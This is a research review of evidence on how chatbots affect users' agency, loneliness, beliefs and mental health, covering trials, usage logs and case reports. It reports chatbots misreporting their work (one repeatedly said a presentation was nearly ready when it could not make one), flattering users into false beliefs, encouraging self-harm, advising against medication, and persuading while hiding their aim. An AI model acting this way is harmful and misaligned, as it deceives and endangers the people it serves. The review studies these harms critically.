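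About 8% of participants said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversation. Around 42% noticed little or no change. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who were socialising more after one week were less lonely after two, but the researchers did not assign anyone to socialise, so this can't show whether socialising reduced their loneliness.

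The heaviest users did not gain the most from giving up AI, although they should have if time with AI displaces time with people. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes part of a person's routines. If they are right, someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years has lost the habit of asking her mother, even if each request takes only a minute.

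A serious limitation is that everyone knew which group they were in. People who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported feeling closer to others because they expected to. The difference in payment may also have affected the result. Those who abstained for 14 days received an $80 bonus, while the one-day group received $5.71, which probably helps explain why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The result remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who value AI most.

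Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Those who had abstained for longer reported using AI less than the others, but among people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not clearly differ between the groups. People might have kept new habits, such as asking a colleague first, even after they could use AI again, and the records are too noisy to rule out a real reduction in use. But if the groups were using ChatGPT equally by then, the lasting difference in loneliness looks a little more like an effect of expectations.

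The follow-up also produced the closest thing to a measure of agency in any of these trials. People who had given up AI for two weeks scored 0.18 SD higher on autonomy and on competence than those who had given it up for a day. The scores come from a questionnaire based on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation. In this theory, autonomy means acting willingly and competence means feeling capable and effective, as Calvo and Peters (2025) explain in *Convivial Conversational Agents*. Someone can willingly let others decide, so a high autonomy score does not show that they are in control. People can also misjudge their own competence, as pupils with a guided tutor did when they overestimated how much they had learned. Neither difference had appeared at the end of the two weeks, when one would most expect it. The result is worth repeating with a test of what people can do as well as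 how they feel.

None of this shows that human-likeness isolates people, because the trial removed AI altogether, and tools that aren't human-like can also replace contact with people, as when someone looks up a recipe online instead of calling her mother. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studies companionship specifically and links sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But the study did not randomly assign people to use companions, and people who are already withdrawing from their friends may be more likely to take one up.

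### Therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots are meant to strengthen users' agency more directly than companion chatbots are. Many draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to question gloomy or fearful thoughts and to face situations they avoid. Patients are supposed to learn to do this on their own.

The first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes how the team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot, and the others went on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression,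 anxiety and disordered eating all improved more with Therabot.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are not getting treatment, and they may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect some soon. People with Therabot got attention and regular prompts as well as therapy, and any of these might have helped. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. But no group in the trial saw a human therapist, so the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as one.

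Pooled results suggest that chatbots modestly reduce depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten trials with 1,301 people and finds that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD. They reduced anxiety by only 0.03 SD across eight trials, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an earlier analysis of 18 trials, which found a smaller benefit for depression (0.26 SD) but a clearer one for anxiety (0.19 SD).

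Those 18 trials provide little evidence about lasting ability. Seven compared the chatbot with a waiting list or no treatment, and most of the others compared it with something undemanding, such as a book. More than half lasted four weeks or less, and only two followed up with participants three months later. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how patients feel while they still have the chatbot. To test lasting ability, they would need to check whether patients who no longer have the app still use the techniques and still go to the places they used to avoid.

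A few newer trials use more demanding comparisons. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot designed for therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. This design can separate the value of the therapy from the value of having something to talk to. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half an SD or more, and most of these chatbots show smaller effects than that against a waiting list. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot against a service that people might actually use instead, but this too was a pilot.

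Only one of these trials comes close to isolating the effect of human-like conversation. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in which 160 people used either a generative AI version of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, or a version that followed fixed rules. Both versions presented Woebot as a friendly helper and told users that it was neither a human nor a therapist. They therefore had the same character but differed in how flexibly they could converse. The trial lasted two weeks with no follow-up, which is too short to show much about recovery, but longer trials could copy its design.

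Some apps aim to keep people well instead of treating them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports gains in well-being among students at several institutions who used Flourish, the app that used no manipulative tactics when people said goodbye. When asked about their experience with the app, 58% of users mentioned better overall well-being without prompting, but only 10% mentioned their social lives. The researchers recommend the app as a support for well-being, not as a replacement for treatment.

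### Following a chatbot's advice

Advice is more directly relevant to agency than mood is, because following advice means doing something. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how often people act on it. A broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen ninth talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done since.

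About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 60% of them said they had followed its advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have counted things they would have done anyway. For example, a woman who was already planning to ask for a pay rise could truthfully say she had followed the chatbot's advice to ask for one.

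People followed the chatbot's advice 62% of the time even when their problem was among the most severe, and more than 60% of the time when the advice itself had high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people do not become more careful as the stakes rise. But how often people should follow advice depends on how good it is, and someone with chest pains who takes a chatbot's advice to see a doctor has not given up their judgment. Fewer than one in a thousand of the chatbot's replies contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter blocked those before anyone read them.

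Some evidence also suggests that people pay attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This is more encouraging than the puzzle experiments, in which people accepted most of the assistant's confident wrong answers. People may notice a bad reason more easily than a wrong number, especially when the advice is about their own lives.

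Following the advice did not clearly make people better off. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no difference. In both groups, people who followed the advice had improved more than those who didn't. This may be because people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

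Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. At the follow-up, users whose chatbot had these details had slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group. The details came only from questionnaires, and an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations might have more influence.

The trial can't show that the advice was useless. It had no group that thought about the same problems alone or discussed them with a friend, and the hobby group did not report what became of its own problems. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of whether a decision was right. Someone who leaves a bad job may be miserable for a month and never regret leaving. The researchers would have needed to ask people whether they understood their options better and still endorsed their choice to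 learn whether the advice increased their agency.

Advice can also change whom people consult next time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. After using a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose among styles of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because they thought its advice was better. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI also changes people's preferences, even when they did not choose to get it from an AI.

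These shifts may affect a person's agency more than any single piece of advice. A sister who has seen someone's last three relationships fail may recognise a fourth mistake and say so without being asked. Someone who stops consulting her loses that check. A person whose relatives give bad advice or none gains from another source, provided it doesn't simply agree with whatever the person says.

### Attachment, addiction and craving

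Psychologists disagree about whether people become attached or addicted to chatbots, partly because they use the words differently. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) sets out the strict definitions used in a review by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and colleagues. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if she wants to stay close to him, turns to him when distressed, gains the confidence to explore the world from his support, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, neglecting other priorities for it, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

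That verdict concerns a lack of evidence, and a different set of studies might change it. The reviewers do not claim to have found every relevant study, and they had to reconstruct their selection after losing the records of their original search. Their warning about vocabulary still seems right. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a main way of managing distress, a difference that counting hours would miss.

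Others already find the language of addiction useful. In the viewpoint article *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that might contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief and anger of Replika users when the company removed erotic role play. It compares these reactions to withdrawal but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosis. Grief is weak evidence of addiction, because people also grieve for friends and pets. It is better evidence of attachment, since distress at separation is one of the four signs of attachment.

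Another reply is that cravings matter whatever people call them. In the month-long British trial, some people came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and *When the market asks no price* treats this as direct support for concern about dependency. A clinician needs a diagnosis to decide on treatment, but agency depends on whether people use a chatbot more than they want to. The chess players who kept pressing a button they knew would hold them back had lost some control, though nobody would call them addicts.

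This reply is convincing in principle, but the trial measured wanting by sadness at parting, and people can be sad to leave and still leave when they meant to.

Evidence about whether people can stop using AI is more relevant, and so far it is mildly reassuring. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 62% of the game players who had continued playing. However, most participants had not been looking for a companion before the trial. Zhao and colleagues asked some ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, and 81% of those who finished the trial did so completely. But they stood to gain $80, and people who felt unable to go two weeks without AI had little reason to sign up.

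## Conversation logs, surveys and case reports

In a trial, researchers decide who gets a chatbot and for how long. The people critics worry about most, such as a man who talks to a chatbot all night because nobody else is awake, seldom join trials. Records of ordinary use include such people and show what users do without a researcher's instructions, but these records rarely show what would have happened if the users had not had a chatbot.

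### What people use chatbots for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied what people type into the most popular chatbot. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 topics, so nobody had to read them.

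About 10.2% of ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. But people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million.

A conversation's topic is little evidence of whether the chatbot helped. The woman who studies geometry with a chatbot and then has it write to her boyfriend would count toward the tutoring share whether it gave her hints or answers. Her request for a reply might well be classed as personal writing, a separate topic that isn't part of the 1.9%. The sample also excluded users who gave an age under 18, and conversations that users had deleted, which may include some of the most intimate.

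An earlier estimate, based on posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think this source made the estimate unrepresentative. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them after a funeral than about one that converted ounces to grams. Much of the evidence about AI companions and delusions has the same weakness.

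Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts then fell steadily through December 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes tutoring, was still one of the three leading uses in 2026, along with writing and looking for information.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 202,590 conversations. About 20% of the conversations were for coursework. The share in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth over three years. Among 449 long-term users, this share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, so new users did not cause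 the rise.

One of the researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request, so most were not companionship. For example, a Nigerian user described paying a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying, and asked what to do. The participants did paid piecework online and two-thirds were men, so the figures represent them better than their countries' populations.

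*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially. About 75% named a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their companion, and only 20% named a dedicated companion app. Research on Replika users may therefore miss most of the people who treat an AI as a friend.

### How to look for harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched for disempowerment in conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations in stages.

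A small model first removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, since empowering such users would be undesirable. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three risks: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions.

For false beliefs, a chatbot might let a mistaken statistic pass in a mild case, endorse a questionable belief in a moderate one, and in a severe one confirm a delusion, such as that the government is plotting against the user. For actions, a mild case is a user asking "should I send this now?" and a severe one is a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. The model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on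 it, and the user's vulnerability.

A high rating means only that harm could easily follow. So when the model rated the risk as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message or had acted on a false belief.

The researchers checked both models against human judgments. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because rating every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe ones. When severe cases are this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand harmless conversations could outnumber them. Claude was also rating its own replies, so the same flaws that produced a bad reply might lead it to rate that reply as harmless. Sharma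 and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### What they found

Severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million sampled. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% (about 720), and signs of an action at odds with the user's values in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers looked for actual harm in moderate-risk cases as well as severe ones, so some of the 720 may not have been among the 1,140. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgment.

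These rates are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. By the same calculation, 48,000 would show a belief that was already distorted.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The rate was about 5% both for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development.

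Claude's average therefore depends on how much people use it for programming. Software made up about 40% of these conversations, while programming made up only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. If software conversations carried no risk and all other conversations were equally risky on both chatbots, risky conversations would be 0.96 ÷ 0.6 = 1.6 times as common on ChatGPT. This is a reason not to apply Claude's rate to other products, though it is not an estimate of ChatGPT's rate, because the two chatbots surely differ in other ways.

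When Claude created a false belief, it more often did so by agreeing with what the user already suspected, in words such as "CONFIRMED", or by claiming certainty about something it could not know, most commonly what another person thought or felt. It rarely invented facts. Users usually invited the agreement. In conversations about surveillance or persecution, they tended to start with a suspicion and return with more supposed evidence after each confirmation, so the belief grew as they talked. Requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages were less likely to escalate, and people mostly came back for the same kind of help at the next step.

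These logs are consistent with the experiments in which a flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right. Those participants had a single conversation, while the severe cases in the logs often ran to dozens of exchanges.

The logs contain some indirect evidence about human-likeness. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. Nearly all the attached users had bonded with the assistant itself rather than a character they had made up, and the role they most often gave it was therapist. People can evidently become attached to an assistant that has no avatar or romantic persona. But attachment may not have caused the harm. Someone in a crisis may cling to a chatbot and lose touch with reality for the same reason, and the same model rated both attachment and harm from the same text.

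Most users with moderate or severe dependence on the chatbot had some human support, and in about a quarter of cases that support had collapsed.

### The rise over time and the thumbs up

Anthropic keeps conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down for longer than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

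Part of the rise may come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users rate 200 conversations in a month, of which ten are risky and 100 are complaints about code that didn't run. If a better model puts an end to those complaints, the risky share doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Topics did shift towards personal matters, but the risky share also rose within the riskiest topics. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, in which case more of their existing troubles would appear in the record.

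For all three risks, users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation. Even conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief scored above average, but those in which the user had acted against their own values scored far below it. The method partly explains this difference, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify such actions. Still, a company relying on ratings would learn about messages that users regretted sending but get mostly praise from users whose delusions its AI had confirmed.

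Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would correct the problem. They created 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, and had Claude write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, the kind of model that scores replies during training, to select the highest-scoring replies. If the model penalised disempowering replies, selecting from more candidates should have made them rarer, but their share hardly changed in either direction. This particular model neither rewarded nor discouraged taking over people's decisions.

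### What the count leaves out

Sharma and colleagues probably undercounted the harms. They could detect a distorted action only if the user came back and complained about it in the same conversation. A man who stops speaking to his brother because a chatbot called the brother a narcissist may not regret it for years, and even then he has no reason to tell the chatbot. Someone who still holds a false belief will not report it as a harm. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a bad decision from one week to the next. Their screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

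The model also flagged some conversations it should not have. It was supposed to find users who called the AI "Master", but it flagged users who made the AI call them that. It may also have mistaken fiction for the user's real beliefs, or a justified suspicion, such as of being stalked by a former partner, for a delusion. These mistakes probably inflate the count of risky conversations more than the count of actual harms, because a conversation counts as an actual harm only if the user gives a further sign of it.

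A rate per conversation also can't be turned into a rate per person, because the risky conversations almost certainly cluster among a small number of users who each have many, while most people have none. If every conversation instead had the same 0.076% chance of severe risk, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 32% chance of at least one severe-risk conversation.

Sharma and colleagues expect AI to empower people greatly in many cases, but they did not count those cases, which is their largest omission. Their scale could not have distinguished these cases from neutral ones, because its lowest level, "none", includes conversations in which a chatbot corrects a user's misunderstanding or helps her work out what she values. For example, a conversation that talks someone out of a dangerous diet gets the same rating as a request for a soup recipe.

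The 0.048% figure is not enough to tell whether Claude does more harm than good to people's beliefs. We would also need a count of the conversations that improved them. If even one conversation in 200 left someone with a truer belief about something that mattered, these gains would outnumber the detected distortions by about ten to one. The distortions might still outweigh the gains, because convincing someone that his family is spying on him does more harm than correcting a date in a school essay does good.

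### Logs from companion apps

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, from film heroes to boyfriends. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use it, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of those who shared chats, 93% had at least one companion-like conversation.

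Asking users for their main reason probably undercounts companionship a good deal, but the shared chats may overstate it. About two-thirds of the shared sessions included romantic or intimate role play. The researchers acknowledge that this can be part of a story, so a user who writes a love scene is not necessarily looking for a partner.

People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was larger among those who used it intensively or told it more about themselves. In general, heavier use was associated with higher well-being, so hours of use by themselves are a poor way to identify who is struggling.

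The obvious alternative explanation is that unhappy people look for companions. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from the chatbot. But the number of close friends and relatives, together with age, gender, relationship status and time on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main reason for using it. The researchers did not measure whether people had been unhappy before they started using the chatbot, so they could not test this explanation directly.

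They tested whether chatbots make up for missing friends. If chatbots do, having a small social circle should matter less to people who use one for company. They found no evidence that it did.

Everyone in the survey was still using Character.AI, so the data exclude people who quit, whether because they had practised conversation there until they no longer needed it or because the app was ruining their sleep. The shared chats are even more selective, since they come from only a fifth of the participants. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) has a similar problem. It draws on a survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, of whom 167 agreed to share their conversations. After the researchers excluded those who had sent only screenshots, 130 remained.

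Selection is a bigger problem when users choose individual moments to share. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts that 10,149 users had shared on Reddit's main Replika forum over the six years to March 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the AI in 29.3% of these items, including harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and false information. They also recorded how far the AI had started the harm or only gone along with it. This distinction is useful because unprompted insults need a different fix from agreement with a user's harmful ideas.

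The 29.3% is a share of what people chose to post. Suppose a user has 1,000 exchanges with Replika and ten are harmful. If she posts half of the harmful ones and one in a hundred of the others, she will post five harmful exchanges and about ten others. About a third of her posts would show harm, although only 1% of her exchanges did. The excerpts are good evidence of the kinds of harm a companion app can do, at least with the cruder software of those years, but they are no evidence of how often that harm happens.

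Interviews add details that are hard to see in a survey. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe a pull to keep talking that starts long before they say goodbye, because their companions ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that she had made him feel better. The conversation could have stopped there, but she asked him to describe the feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you."

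*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Some users practised relationships or explored their identity with a companion. Others sought constant reassurance, had a character drift into unwanted sexual talk, or were distressed when the company changed what the chatbot remembered. Practising a difficult conversation may well build an ability that teenagers can use elsewhere, but we can't tell from a forum post whether they did.

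### Feeling more capable

The interviews and diaries that Beacock and colleagues collected are the best evidence that many people feel AI increases their agency. Some participants cited specific results. Charmaine, who works in Singapore, said the emails and meeting notes she prepared with AI had earned her higher pay and new respect from male colleagues. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what questions to ask about support services but now felt able to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees.

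Participants still felt this way even when the chatbot failed badly. Rhonda, the business owner who had left a religious cult, asked for an investor presentation, and the chatbot told her several times that it was nearly ready. Ten hours before the meeting, she found that the chatbot could not produce it. She made the slides herself but kept using AI because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

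A person's sense of agency can differ from what she can actually do for several reasons. One is that nobody sees what would have happened without the AI. Charmaine might have won the same promotion by practising her emails for a year, and she would then also be able to write them alone. Another is that a finished email is easier to notice than a skill someone did not acquire. The Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

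Praise can also produce the feeling directly. Sheilagh, a musician at the start of her career, said it felt as though the AI was "invested in my growth". If that confidence leads her to finish a record, she will have evidence that her agency has grown. But a chatbot that praised everyone would make her feel the same, so she can't tell from that feeling alone whether she is talking to one.

People whose lives were unpredictable or who had little support tended to report the largest gains. Angela, an American who had recently lost a parent and was juggling several jobs, called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Her report could be accurate, since a mediocre adviser may help someone who has none more than someone who already has three good ones. But Sharma and colleagues found harm most often in conversations with users like her. The people with the most to gain from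 a chatbot may also be the easiest for it to mislead, and researchers cannot tell from interviews alone whether someone was helped or misled.

In principle, researchers could check this without much difficulty by comparing Charmaine's pay over time with that of similar colleagues who did not use AI, or by asking Koh to question an unfamiliar clinician without a chatbot.

Surveys of workers and students also mostly ask for impressions, and the answers depend on the question. When researchers asked Microsoft developers what AI had made possible, many described new kinds of work, but that question encouraged positive answers. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) instead read essays on whether AI changes what it means to learn, written by 49 pupils, mostly about 17, at three schools in Switzerland. In 39 of the essays, pupils linked reliance on AI to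 less thinking. One wrote, "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain".

The essays are a small sample, and pupils writing an argument for school may say what they think a teacher wants to read. Eight said that AI could deepen thinking, and about half asked for an AI that would support their thinking, for example by questioning them or giving feedback without the solution. Such an AI would resemble the guided tutors in the trials, although pupils who praise such a tutor in an essay may still ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

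### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. According to the complaint, he had become dependent on the chatbot, and in their last exchange it encouraged him to kill himself. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to deluded and distressed users, includes the case in a table drawn from journalism, medical reports and court filings.

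A medical case report in the same table describes a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis for the first time while trying to "digitally resurrect" a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had also gone 36 hours without sleep and had started taking stimulants again. In another entry, a mother said a chatbot had told her son to stop taking his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous.

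A legal complaint gives one side's account and is written to win a case, but it can make a transcript public. A doctor who writes a case report has examined the patient, but usually has to rely on her account of the months before. The mother's account is second-hand. Where the full conversation survives, it can settle what the chatbot said. In the medication case, what it said would be serious whatever else was going on in the young man's life.

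It is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the outcome. When doctors suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, they check whether the symptoms began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped taking it and returned when she resumed. A chatbot's influence is harder to isolate than a drug's. The woman's sleeplessness, stimulants and grief could each have contributed to her psychosis. The chatbot might have kept her awake, supplied the content of her delusion or merely been where she expressed it, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

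Collections of cases help show how delusions develop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports from users and people who knew them, and its raters found delusions in 102. Neither collection can be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user, because people joined by reporting harm. The first study also excluded logs that showed no delusions, so finding delusions in every participant would only reflect how the logs were selected.

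*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, reports OpenAI's 2025 estimates of how common such signs are among all its users. In a given week, about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

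Many of those people would have been ill or suicidal even without a chatbot. If 20 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, whatever technology they use, a product with 800 million adult users would see 160,000 new cases a year even if it were harmless. Newspapers could report a tragic case every day even if the product had caused none of them. But more than a million people a week appear to tell a chatbot about plans to end their lives, so its replies matter a great deal even if it had no part in their distress.

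Some of those replies may have saved lives. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which Replika users said that their chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Few gains in agency could be larger, since a person who dies can't pursue any aim. But these reports need the same scrutiny as the reports of harm. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and a user who credits Replika can't know whether a phone call or a night's sleep would have helped as much. Surveys are also less likely to include people whom the app failed to help in a crisis, because some of them may have died.

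A single case can still justify a change. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a child to kill himself, its maker has a fault to fix, even if the fault is rare and the chatbot helps other users. The company does not need proof that the reply caused a death before it fixes the chatbot.

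## Tests of remedies in design and law

A company that finds a harmful pattern in its chatbot can add a label, slow users down, make the chatbot less human-like, or retrain the model. A label is the cheapest option and the one lawmakers have asked for most often.

### Labels and reminders

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot used the most effective instructions from Hackenburg's political experiments, which were to rely on facts and hide its aim. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner, modelled on the European Union's design, that marked the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its purpose.

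The AI label made no detectable difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points. Among people who saw both the label and the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier.

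The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels also seem to have little effect on how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the case for a policy attributed to either an expert AI model or a human policy expert, and the AI label did not make it less persuasive.

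Showing people the chatbot's instructions clearly weakened its influence, but the experiment did not test whether this made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone who dismisses a true argument because a campaign paid for it is no better informed. Part of the effect may also have come from learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, an order that an honest campaign would have no reason to give. A dishonest campaign could write a false disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

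Warnings about flattery have had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this had harmed people's relationships. These lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But people remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends, though the margins of error allow for a small benefit. Because everyone used the flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show what share of its influence remained despite the warnings.

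Disclosure may have worked only against the political chatbot because the card in that experiment described exactly what the chatbot would try to do, while the banner warned only that the other chatbot "may" agree too readily. A user can accept that warning and still think the chatbot is right in her case. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also found that the warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for. A fairer test of disclosure would tell people that the chatbot is instructed to call their behaviour justified. Even that might fail, because people have less reason to resist hearing that they behaved well than to resist a stranger's view on taxes.

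Some laws require companies to remind users throughout a conversation that they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports on an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology. They argue that people with companion chatbots already know what they are talking to, and that many confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder meant to weaken the bond might strengthen it. A reminder could also make lonely people feel lonelier, because the only one who seems to listen to them isn't a person. In the worst case, they fear, it could feed suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot.

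These warnings are in some tension, because if users already know that the chatbot is a machine, it is not obvious why a reminder would hurt them. The most likely explanation is timing, since people who know a painful fact may still not want to be reminded of it every three hours. But the argument rests on interviews, forum posts and reasoning, not on a trial in which some lonely users got reminders and others did not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

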